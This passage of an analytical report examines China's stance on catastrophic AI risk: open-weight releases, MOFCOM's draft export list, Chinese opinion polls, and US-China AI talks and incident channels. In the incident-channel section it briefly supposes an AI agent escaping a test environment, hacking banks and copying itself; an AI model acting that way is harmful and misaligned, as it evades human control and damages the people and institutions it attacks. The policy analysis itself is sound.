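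Releasing a model's weights is weak evidence that its developer is unconcerned about catastrophic risk when concerned developers also have reasons to publish. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of 100 developers are unconcerned and the other 50 are concerned but short of chips and customers. If an unconcerned developer publishes a given model with probability 0.9 and a concerned one with probability 0.6, then 45 unconcerned and 30 concerned developers publish, so 60 per cent of those that publish are unconcerned. An observer who initially thought a developer 50 per cent likely to be unconcerned should therefore raise that estimate only to 60 per cent after a release, and one who started at 30 per cent should raise it to 39.

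A company's successive releases are not independent evidence, because the chip shortage that led it to publish its first model was still there when it published its third. Treating three releases as independent would wrongly raise the observer's estimate from 50 to 77 per cent.

The result depends mostly on the second probability, that a concerned developer would publish. If a model was plainly dangerous and the developer knew it, that probability might be 0.2, and a release would then raise the estimate of unconcern to 82 per cent. The dispute is therefore about how dangerous the model was and what the company had done to find out. Releasing K3 is stronger evidence of unconcern at Moonshot than releasing GLM-5.2 is at Z.ai, because Moonshot had a government evaluation available. The estimate for Moonshot is still well below 82 per cent, because the same evaluation also found that K3 was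 far weaker than the models its users could already rent.

With the original numbers, a decision not to publish would be much more informative. Only 5 of the unconcerned developers and 20 of the concerned ones would not publish, so the chance that such a company was unconcerned would fall to 20 per cent. This reasoning doesn't suit every company. Alibaba, for example, has a large cloud business, which gives it good commercial reasons to keep a model closed whether or not it worries about pathogens.

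The same caution applies to American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money by selling access, so their closed models are weak evidence of concern. Western companies have also published weights, including Meta with its Llama models from 2023 and Mistral for much of its history. Critics called Meta reckless, but few of them concluded that Americans in general did not care about catastrophe.

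OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are a better standard of comparison. Before the release, OpenAI trained versions of the larger model to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. The release shows that a company can run such tests and still publish a model's weights. Moonshot rushed K3, but Z.ai took a step toward this standard by evaluating GLM-5.3 with outside partners.

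The US government has not treated published weights as the main danger either. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, two days before it was due to take effect.

### Tiered governance

Several Chinese legal scholars want the state to decide which models companies may publish. They call the idea "tiered governance" (*fenji guanli*, 分级管理). The clearest version came from Chen Bing of Nankai University, at a roundtable that the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held in May 2026. Chen proposed three levels of control:

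- Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would only have to file with a regulator.
- Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
- Developers would in principle not publish core technology that affects national security, or would do so only within strict limits.

Huang Li, another scholar, ties the limits directly to catastrophic risk. She would bar companies from releasing a model's weights if people could use them to work out how to make biological or chemical weapons, or to find weaknesses in computer systems. The second condition, if interpreted strictly, would probably have prevented the release of Kimi K3.

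Cheung and Wang write that Beijing is "converging" on this approach, which goes further than their evidence, since they acknowledge that scholars and state media are still only discussing it. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* described the tiers as a single unofficial proposal, when officials had decided nothing.

Officials were discussing limits, however. MOFCOM had been meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai behind closed doors since June, and the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Officials at those meetings also raised the idea of treating the theft or leakage of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' warnings that regulation might soon change.

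### Announcement No. 48

The change came in October with Announcement No. 48, MOFCOM's draft list of technologies. The draft would ban companies from exporting 14 technologies across AI, biomedicine and solar power, and require a licence to export 26 others.

For large models, the draft uses measures that a company can check itself. Yuyuan Tantian lists three: more than 10^26 computing operations, more than two trillion parameters, or abilities that rank among the world's top ten. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold, while GLM-5.3 Flash, which is smaller than GLM-5.3 at 320 billion parameters, is far below it.

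All three measure danger only indirectly. Computing power and size are rough guides to a model's capability, and a small model trained on biology could be more dangerous than a large one that writes good advertisements. A top-ten rank also depends on how good competitors' models are, so a model could fall from ninth place to eleventh while remaining just as useful to a terrorist.

Other limits would depend on the training data or the technology's intended use. Companies could not export a model of any size that they had trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", and would need a licence if they had used "important data". Advanced agent technology would be restricted, or banned if it was mainly for critical infrastructure, the defence industry or core government work.

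The draft restricts open-weight models only lightly. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) excludes any technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. This exclusion covers the published weights of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Future releases would qualify for an automatic licence, which a MOFCOM spokesperson described as "report and export" (即报即出), meaning a company could proceed almost as soon as it had filed.

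One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with MOFCOM before exporting any technology on the draft list, and exports already under way are not exempt. The rule covers selling the technology to a foreign buyer, licensing it for use abroad, and any deal that puts its Chinese owner under foreign control. Companies mainly have to name the recipient and the country, describe the technology and its purpose, and estimate the price. MOFCOM's summary of the required information does not mention safety test results.

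Registration has not been much of an obstacle. Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered, published models openly and licensed them for use abroad, all within a week. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) noted that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models before then.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The announcement sets no date for a final version, and the registration rule stays in force until the revised list takes effect.

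### Safety, leakage or leverage?

The ministry presents the draft mainly as a safety measure. Its spokesperson singled out AI that writes and disguises malicious code, warning that criminals or other non-state groups could use it against critical infrastructure. The draft would ban the export of such AI and of some technologies involving dangerous microbes, and would restrict AI that helps to find software flaws. The ministry's explanation is credible for these items, because foreign rivals gain little commercially from malicious code.

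Preventing catastrophe does not explain the whole list. A rule with that aim would be strictest about releases that nobody can reverse, but the draft gives open publication an automatic licence. A company must apply for permission, however, to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers, even though it knows who that customer is. Chen's proposal would have required a security assessment of frontier models before publication, so the draft is much milder on open weights than the scholars wanted.

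Fear of losing valuable technology explains more. It fits the top-ten rank, the items on chips and solar panels, and the rule on foreign takeovers, which recalls Beijing's decision to undo Meta's purchase of Manus. The spokesperson also promised to remove technologies from the list once they were no longer advanced, which makes sense if the aim is to protect a lead. Safety could also justify removing them, since an outdated model adds little danger when better ones are freely available, but the better ones may be closed models with safeguards. Fear of losing technology doesn't easily explain the gentle treatment of open weights either, because a company that publishes its model gives the technology to every competitor.

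Leverage may account for that gap. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argued that Beijing was making clear that it could shut off the supply of open models, but was not doing so. Officials now grant licences automatically but could later refuse them, and foreign companies that depend on Chinese models have to consider that. The ministry also promised easier exports for cooperation among members of WAICO, which gives countries a reason to join. However, Yuyuan Tantian reports that officials were preparing the draft in the first half of the year and adjusted it as companies raised concerns, which looks more like ordinary industrial regulation than a threat. Officials were probably motivated mainly by concern about leakage and to a lesser extent by safety, with leverage as a welcome by-product.

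Webster had warned in August against expecting a crackdown, and No. 48's treatment of open weights largely supports his view. He reasoned that Beijing could have stopped any of the year's big releases, so it evidently did not consider their risks unacceptable. He doubted that fear of dissidents would change its mind, because the Party already watches the Chinese internet closely. He thought a serious cyberattack might, or a laboratory demonstration that a model could help create a pathogen. Even then, officials could order companies to filter their training data or strengthen refusals and still let them release the weights. Webster compared asking when China will close its models to the decades that American scholars spent asking when it would become a democracy.

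## What do surveys of the Chinese public and researchers show?

People in China are much keener on AI than Americans are, but that doesn't mean they don't worry about its dangers. Although none of the five claims is about the public, its views matter here because a worried public might put some pressure on Beijing to be careful, which an indifferent one would not.

### Enthusiasm for AI

The Chinese public is much more enthusiastic about AI than the American or British public. In October 2025 Edelman, a public relations firm, polled about 1,000 people online in each of five countries for its *Flash Poll* (2025), asking, "How much do you trust the below technology?" In China 87 per cent of respondents trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States and 36 per cent in Britain. Among Chinese respondents, 54 per cent embraced the growing use of AI and 10 per cent rejected it, compared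 with 17 per cent and 49 per cent of Americans.

Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford University's latest AI Index, in which more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents but less than 45 per cent of Americans saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. The opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on an Ipsos poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025.

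All these questions are about AI in general. Respondents are probably thinking of chatbots and translation apps, and they can like those without having any view on engineered pathogens.

### Extinction and control

One recent poll did ask Chinese respondents about threats to humanity. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people online in each of nine countries between January and March 2026 for *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a study of attitudes to military AI. The table shows the average answers to five statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), where 4 is neutral.

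| Statement | China | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity" | 4.89 | 5.59 | 5.60 |
| "As AI increasingly takes over decision-making, we risk losing control over our lives" | 4.20 | 5.27 | 5.34 |
| "AI is likely to cause widespread job displacement and unemployment" | 4.67 | 5.23 | 5.36 |
| "AI will help humanity to address existential threats more successfully" | 5.14 | 4.44 | 4.24 |
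| "AI will drive significant economic expansion" in the respondent's country | 5.36 | 4.68 | 4.51 |

On average, Chinese respondents agreed that unchecked AI could threaten humanity, though less strongly than Americans and Britons did. The 0.7-point gap with the United States is too large to be due to chance, but it is moderate because answers within each country typically differed from the average by about 1.6 points. Italians averaged 4.85, almost the same as the Chinese, and that score is not taken as a sign that Italy ignores AI safety.

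The second statement gives the sceptics more support, because the Chinese average was the lowest of the nine countries and barely above neutral. But losing control over our lives is different from losing control of an AI system, and a respondent might think of an algorithm that decides who gets a loan.

Chinese respondents agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, averaging 5.49 against 6.05 for Americans. Yet Chinese respondents were more willing to accept an AI defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, rating its appropriateness at 4.98, against 4.31 in the United States and 3.89 in Britain.

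Jungherr and colleagues did not ask how likely a catastrophe was or how soon it might happen. Someone who agreed that unchecked AI "could" threaten humanity might put the chance at one in ten or one in a million.

### Regulation without a pause

Most Chinese respondents in a large international study accepted AI but also thought it needed regulation. The University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG began the study, which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, in November 2024, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 92 per cent of Chinese respondents accepted or approved of AI and only 10 per cent thought its risks outweighed its benefits. Yet 67 per cent were concerned about negative outcomes, 63 per cent thought regulation necessary,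 and 86 per cent wanted laws and action against AI-generated misinformation.

The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reported that 70 per cent of people across all 47 countries thought regulation necessary, so the Chinese figure is only slightly below average. The difference is larger for satisfaction with existing safeguards. In China 69 per cent considered them sufficient, while Jersey Finance's *Global Study* reports that 43 per cent of people worldwide found current regulations adequate. The comparison is rough because the wording differs a little.

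The two shares, 63 and 69 per cent, add up to 132, so at least 32 per cent of Chinese respondents must have thought both that regulation was necessary and that current safeguards were sufficient. For these people, supporting regulation probably meant approving of China's existing rules rather than wanting stricter ones.

Support for stopping development is much weaker. *Survey*, an online account of a poll of Chinese students, cites an earlier poll about the pause letter of March 2023, in which only 5.65 per cent of participants supported a six-month pause on all research into large AI models. The letter asked for a pause only on systems more powerful than GPT-4, so this figure understates support for some kind of pause. In the same poll, 90.81 per cent agreed that a framework for ethics, safety and governance should be mandatory for every large model used in social services. Both results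 make sense if people want safe products but see no reason to wait for them.

### Students at two elite universities

The student poll took place about a year after the pause letter. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, it collected 1,028 valid responses, split almost equally between Peking University and Tsinghua University. Many future officials and AI researchers study at these universities, so their students' opinions may matter more than the average citizen's.

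*Survey* reports that about 80 per cent of the students expected AI to do more good than harm, and 85.3 per cent agreed that the Chinese government should regulate it. At least 65 per cent must therefore have held both views. A Harris–MITRE poll in November 2022 found 82 per cent support for regulation among Americans, who are far less optimistic about AI. Optimism about AI is evidently a poor predictor of whether someone wants it regulated.

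The students were less worried about extinction. They ranked AI last among the listed threats to humanity's existence, even though half of them expected it to become more intelligent than people. Among the dangers of AI itself, they put surveillance first, followed by misinformation and then existential risk. About 61 per cent thought that safe AI would require cooperation between the United States and China. These answers suggest that students at China's best universities know about the catastrophic risks of AI but consider other risks more pressing, much as CAICT did in its ranking.

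The sample was not random. The researchers recruited students through "Treehole" (树洞), an online platform that each university runs only for its own members. Students interested in AI were probably more likely to take part, although a small payment may have attracted some others. The poll also dates from around 2024, before AI agents were in wide use in China.

### The missing answers from researchers

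A poll of Chinese AI researchers would be more relevant to claim 2, because the eminent scientists who have signed warnings may not be typical of their field. International polls don't settle whether they are. AI Impacts, a research project that has polled AI researchers since 2016, asked them to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Half of the respondents put it at 5 per cent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. This figure combines answers from researchers in different countries, so it could hide a large difference between Chinese and American opinion.

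AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He declined after reading the questions, objecting that many of them were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction. If other sceptics react as he did, such polls exaggerate concern wherever they are run, and a Chinese version would have the same problem.

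None of the polls described here reports the views of Chinese AI researchers separately, so they don't show how many Chinese scientists doubt the extreme risks. To find out, pollsters could invite a random sample of authors at Chinese institutions to say, anonymously and in Chinese, how likely they think a catastrophe is and whether they would accept slower progress to avoid one.

### How far to trust the answers

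Ipsos and Edelman both used online samples. Edelman puts China's internet penetration at 92 per cent, so an online survey can't reach more than 100 million people. Both companies set quotas for age, gender and region, but neither lists one for rural residents. Edelman acknowledges that online samples in countries with lower internet access tend to be younger, more urban and richer. The results may therefore overrepresent people who use AI every day and have gained from China's growth.

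Some respondents may also give whatever answer seems safe. Edelman did not ask people in China whether they trusted government leaders or regulators to tell the truth about AI, but did ask in the other four countries. The students had to submit their WeChat IDs to get paid, which could have made them cautious about criticising official policy, but one of the researchers said in *Survey* that the students they met seemed quite unworried about taking part.

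People afraid to answer a survey question would often decline to answer it, and few respondents in China did so in the Ipsos poll. Of the 1,000 respondents in each country, 945 in China rated the statement about existential threats, compared with 894 in the United States.

A more likely distortion is that Chinese respondents tend to give positive answers in general. In China, 84 per cent told Edelman that they trusted technology influencers to tell the truth about generative AI, almost as many as trusted scientists. In the United States, 27 per cent trusted influencers. If Chinese respondents trust nearly everyone they are asked about, their 87 per cent trust in AI is less remarkable. But the same tendency could have inflated Chinese agreement that AI threatens humanity, so correcting for it would not necessarily make the public look more worried.

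Translation makes comparison harder still. Ipsos translated Jungherr and colleagues' questionnaire from German into English, and then from English into Chinese. The mainland Chinese version drops the word "risk" from the statement about control, which becomes "we may lose control of our lives". The ends of the scale are 强烈反对 and 强烈赞同, which are closer to "strongly oppose" and "strongly endorse" than to "disagree" and "agree", so a person who believes that AI might destroy humanity could still hesitate to endorse the idea.

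The version for Taiwan kept the word for risk and used the ordinary words for agreeing and disagreeing. Taiwanese respondents averaged 5.33 on existential threats and 5.11 on control, well above the mainland figures. Differences in politics and media could also explain the gap, so it is unclear how much the wording mattered. A question about AI *anquan* would be even harder to interpret because the word is broad.

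### Trust, fear and what people hear

Even if Chinese people consider AI as dangerous as people elsewhere do, they may worry less about it because they expect the state to deal with the danger. Edelman (2026) found that trust in business, government, media and non-governmental organisations averaged 80 per cent in China, 47 per cent in the United States and 44 per cent in Britain.

The Ipsos results fit this explanation. The statement about existential threats referred to "unchecked" AI, so respondents who trusted the government to keep AI in check could still agree with it. The gap between Chinese and American answers was smaller on that statement than on the one about losing control, which had no such condition. But the two statements differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

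This trust may be poorly informed. Only 49 per cent of the Chinese respondents in the KPMG study knew of any AI regulations or policies in their country, so at least 20 per cent considered the safeguards sufficient without knowing of any. Few respondents can have known that those safeguards do little about catastrophic risks.

Asterisk suggests that apparent enthusiasm for AI may reflect fear, because people who remember the mass layoffs of the 1990s may rush to adopt AI to avoid being left behind. Edelman's *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026) provides some support for the idea that the public mood is less cheerful than the AI polls suggest. The share of Chinese respondents who expect the next generation to be better off fell by 13 percentage points in a year. But when Edelman asked about generative AI specifically, only 26 per cent of Chinese respondents expected people like them to be left behind,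 compared with 54 per cent of Americans. Fear of being left behind is therefore unlikely to explain most of the enthusiasm.

Low worry about AI in Chinese polls could partly reflect censorship, which limits the bad news people see. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* reported that censors had removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and that state media had compared people concerned about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddites, the English workers who smashed textile machines. The newspaper suggested that officials who promote AI as a source of economic growth may also be silencing pessimists.

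But state media have not suppressed every sign of worry. *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China* (Soo, 2018) reports that 76.3 per cent of 8,000 people surveyed by the state broadcaster CCTV and Tencent's research arm saw certain forms of AI as a threat to their privacy. Soo noted that this challenged a popular notion that Chinese people cared little about giving up personal data.

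### What public opinion can change in Beijing

Chinese officials study what people think of AI, though sometimes with adoption in mind. In *Cognition and Empowerment*, Yang and Zhang (2024) studied how AI spreads by examining who knew about it and used it, based on polls of urban residents that the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences carried out in 2019 and 2023.

The public probably has the most influence on policy about harms that people can see, such as deepfakes and chatbots that form relationships with children. Anger about these could threaten social stability, which the Party cares about, and Beijing has issued binding rules on both. But public pressure may not have produced those rules, since officials had their own reasons to control what circulates online.

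The public has much less to react to when the risk is catastrophic, because nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. Even a worried public would have few ways to stop the leadership if it decided to race, because Chinese citizens cannot vote the government out and the country has no independent unions to organise workers against automation.

Chinese leaders would probably meet little public resistance to stricter safety rules, judging by the support for mandatory governance. A long pause would be harder to justify to people who expect AI to make them richer, particularly now that the government has set a target for AI to reach 90 per cent of Chinese society by 2030. Censorship and official campaigns could reduce public opposition, but local governments and companies would still have plans that depended on growth.

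A worried public also doesn't guarantee a cautious government. Americans are more worried than Chinese people about every AI risk in the Ipsos table, yet the US government revoked Biden's executive order on AI. There is similarly little reason to infer Beijing's policy from Chinese polls.

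## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI risk?

Talks between the American and Chinese governments about AI have depended more on the two countries' relations over trade, chips and Taiwan than on public worry. In three years the talks have produced one shared statement on nuclear weapons and promises to hold regular dialogue and warn each other about AI incidents. Neither government has accepted any limit on the models its companies may build.

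### Biden and Xi

After Beijing dropped its early resistance, Joe Biden and Xi discussed AI in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. The White House said they affirmed "the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. The leaders made no joint pledge that day to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons, although some newspapers had predicted one.

The talks took another six months to arrange. The two delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and afterwards each government published its own account instead of a joint statement. The Americans had raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing the technology. They set no date for another meeting. In August the two sides agreed to hold a second round at a suitable time, but it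 did not take place while Biden was president.

The most specific result came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed on the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for prudence in developing military AI. The United States, Britain and France had all taken the same position on nuclear decisions in 2022, so China's agreement was the new part. It was a little more surprising because Beijing had suspended arms control talks with Washington that July in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan. Two months before Lima, China had also declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint on military AI, which contained similar language about nuclear weapons.

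The statement covers only the decision to launch, not the systems used to detect an attack. A president who ordered a strike because an AI system mistook a flock of birds for missiles would still have kept the promise. Neither country can check the other's compliance, because neither lets the other inspect its nuclear command system. The promise also required little of either country, since leaders have no obvious wish to hand such a decision to a machine. Still, Xi personally accepted that one use of AI could be catastrophic and that people must control it.

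Official talks on AI then stopped. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the two countries spent much of the year in a trade war. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, China's account of the meeting listed AI among promising areas for cooperation, but no AI talks followed for almost a year.

### Why the talks resumed

One reason was Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026 but gave only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The American debate that followed was about an easily pictured danger, such as a criminal gang using a similar model to break into banks. Officials who had mocked AI safety could worry about that without believing machines might escape human control.

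Washington could worry about the technology spreading. Beijing had its own reason to be interested, because Americans had the strongest hacking tools and China could be a target. China's minister of state security later named Mythos as a cyber threat.

AI probably came up because of Mythos, but the meetings took place because relations over trade had improved. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the first American president to do so since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May presented the visit mainly as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry. The leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and to meet again in Washington in the autumn. They made their detailed commitments on AI at that second meeting.

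By September, prominent people in American technology and politics had been calling for stricter AI regulation for weeks, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article republished by ChinaTechNews.

### Trade officials take over

On 20 September 2026, 28 months after the Geneva talks, US and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in New York, during trade talks between Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the subject in one sentence at the end. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that, four days after the meeting, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz,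 2026) reported that Bessent had concentrated on creating a channel for AI incidents.

China's foreign ministry had led the Chinese side in Geneva. The switch to He, who sits on the Politburo, addresses Matt Sheehan's complaint that the Chinese officials who talk to Americans often have little power. But trade negotiators are not experts on how models fail, and they must also settle tariffs, farm goods and rare earths. A dispute over any of these could hold up the work on AI, as disputes over chips and Taiwan have held up other talks.

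### Two versions of the September deal

Trump lowered expectations on the morning of 24 September, hours before he received Xi at the White House. He wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was also China's position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

Xi said publicly that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to ensure that AI "is always under human control" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). In China's account of the private talks, he told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

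After Xi left, the White House published its list of results from the state visit in a *Fact Sheet* (2026), and China's State Council published its own. The two lists match closely, but not completely, on AI.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | "established" | agreed to establish |
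| Purpose | exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

The two governments' accounts also differ on what to call the technology. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's new term for all AI, including ordinary chatbots, not just the vastly superhuman systems that Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote about. Trump thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", according to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). On 29 September he signed an order replacing the old term, which the White House announced in another *Fact Sheet* (2026). The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to the new name, but the Chinese government continued to write "AI", and Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight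 outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) did not list a change of name among the outcomes. This discrepancy is a reason for outsiders to be careful with anything that only one of the governments reports.

The dialogue and the channel pass that test because both governments announced them. Separately from the eight outcomes, the Chinese list included an agreement that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs but quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". His description is fair, provided that the institutions are set up.

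### How an incident channel would work

The channel could help most when one country sees the effects of an incident and the other knows the cause. For example, an American company's AI agent might escape a test environment and start breaking into Chinese banks. If Chinese investigators traced the attack to American computers, they might well conclude that the US government had ordered it. A prompt message from Washington, with technical details that help to stop the agent, could prevent retaliation. Bessent said the wider dialogue should similarly "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

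For the channel to work, officials need to know in advance what they must report. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. China's 2025 guidelines on AI emergencies do not explicitly cover frontier risks, so China could not simply use them to define a reportable incident in the talks.

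A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a more precise precedent for reporting AI incidents than the Cold War hotline. Each side agreed to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon, and both knew what kind of event they had to report. An AI incident is harder to define, since a laboratory may not know for days whether its agent has copied itself elsewhere. Reporting the fault also reveals something about the model to a rival.

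A channel is also useless if one side doesn't answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing declined. The best evidence that the new channel matters would be a government using it to report something embarrassing.

### The Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out what Washington wanted from the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was more ambitious than the September texts, in which the two sides promised only to exchange views. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

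Six days later Washington tightened restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. Michelle Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) described hand-holding and a brief hug. One consultant told Ng that farm trade was far easier to advance than AI or chip controls.

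On AI, the two presidents sounded further apart than they had in Washington. Trump publicly opposed strong rules on the technology and said he would not allow them. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted his warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for AI to remain under human control. Xi wanted the two countries to "strengthen communication and coordination" against AI's safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Western researchers would recognise the loss of human control as a hazard, but Xi did not propose a measure to deal with it.

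### Did they agree on "minimum guardrails"?

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to establish minimum guardrails, based on an interview Trump gave to NBC after the meeting. Trump said that he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimal guardrails. In Reuters' account of the same interview, carried by the Danish newspaper B.T. in *Trump* (2026), a reporter asked what "minimal" meant, and Trump replied that they had not gone into definitions.

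That describes a shared opinion, reported by one of the two people who held it. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention guardrails. The White House does not seem to have published a list of results for Shenzhen like those of May and September, though it did publicise a Fox News interview in *ICYMI* (2026). No official text shows that the two governments agreed on guardrails, and Trump's public remarks the same day make it unlikely that he had accepted any that would restrict American companies. He may well have told Xi that some guardrails were a good idea. Even that would be a change from September, when he expected none.

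It is less clear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. On 17 November EconoTimes still described it as due. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions an action plan for the whole relationship but no round of AI talks, either held or scheduled. Chinese state media had reported the New York talks in September within a day. China's commerce ministry also announced that the new Board of Trade had met by video on 13 November, so officials were willing to publicise routine meetings that month.

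The leaders' own conversation may have been meant to count as the next round. IANS had suggested in September that "the next exchange" referred to their expected meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent said that the meeting would advance the dialogue. The American wording, an exchange "by November", could cover such a meeting. But the conversation lasted an hour and also had to cover Taiwan, tariffs, drugs and Iran, so most people would not call it a round of talks on AI. Officials may also have met without announcing it. The official readouts do not confirm that the round took place, so a count of the rounds since 2023 can safely include only Geneva and New York.

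### What the agreements leave out

The two governments have not agreed on a threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. Neither government's September text includes any of the red lines from the IDAIS statements. Without a threshold, American and Chinese officials could disagree about whether the same test result was alarming.

Under Bessent's plan, each side would describe how it tests models, but neither could inspect the other's laboratories or repeat the tests. The descriptions may be limited, since Chinese officials would have to rely on whatever tests companies and state-backed laboratories chose to run. Both sides would also have to withhold details of some tests, because a good method for measuring whether a model can attack a power grid also partly explains how to attack one.

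Neither government has promised to slow AI development. The agreements do not cap computing power, delay any release or commit either side to hold back if the other does. Such talks may or may not eventually lead to mutual restraint, but so far they mostly offer protection against accidents and misunderstandings between two countries that both intend to keep developing AI.

### Who was reluctant, and when

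Claim 1, that Beijing would refuse to talk, was roughly true of bilateral talks for part of 2023 but has been false since the Woodside summit. China attended the Geneva talks, accepted the nuclear statement, and announced the dialogue and the incident channel in its own official texts.

Washington then became the reluctant side. In 2025 senior American officials ridiculed AI safety while Xi's side listed it as a field for cooperation. In September 2026 the American government was divided, with Bessent negotiating the incident channel while Trump resisted any new guardrails. The two presidents' public statements that autumn, taken alone, would have suggested that the United States was the country that did not care about the issue.

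That guess would give Xi too much credit. Beijing gives up little by talking, and it gains recognition as Washington's equal in AI and a chance to complain about chip controls. The dialogue and the channel would count as institutions, the second grade of evidence, if they had staff and regular meetings, but for now they are closer to pledges. Trump's assertion that China also wanted to leave AI where it was does not fit what Xi said in public. It fits the agreements better, because the official accounts give no sign that Xi asked for any limit binding Chinese companies.

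## Would China match Western restraint?

No Western government has ordered its AI companies to slow down, so Beijing has never had to decide whether to do the same. Claim 5, that China would accept no costly restraint even if others did, is therefore a forecast, although people often treat it as a fact. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears people argue that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't unless China slows down too, and China won't. He adds that very intelligent people in the AI industry have told him they were not experts on China and then immediately defended American strategy.

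A government can sincerely fear a catastrophe and race anyway. Its choice depends on how much it expects to gain by racing alone and how far it trusts its rival. Xi's speeches on human control are therefore not enough to show that China would join a slowdown.

### Two games

Suppose two governments must each choose between racing to build stronger AI and holding back. The table gives one government's values for the four outcomes in two different games. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. The other government's values are the same with the roles reversed.

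| This government | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| races | holds back | 4 | 2 |
| holds back | holds back | 3 | 3 |
| races | races | 1 | 1 |
| holds back | races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a government that expects its rival to hold back gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If it expects the rival to race, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. It therefore races in either case. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had held back.

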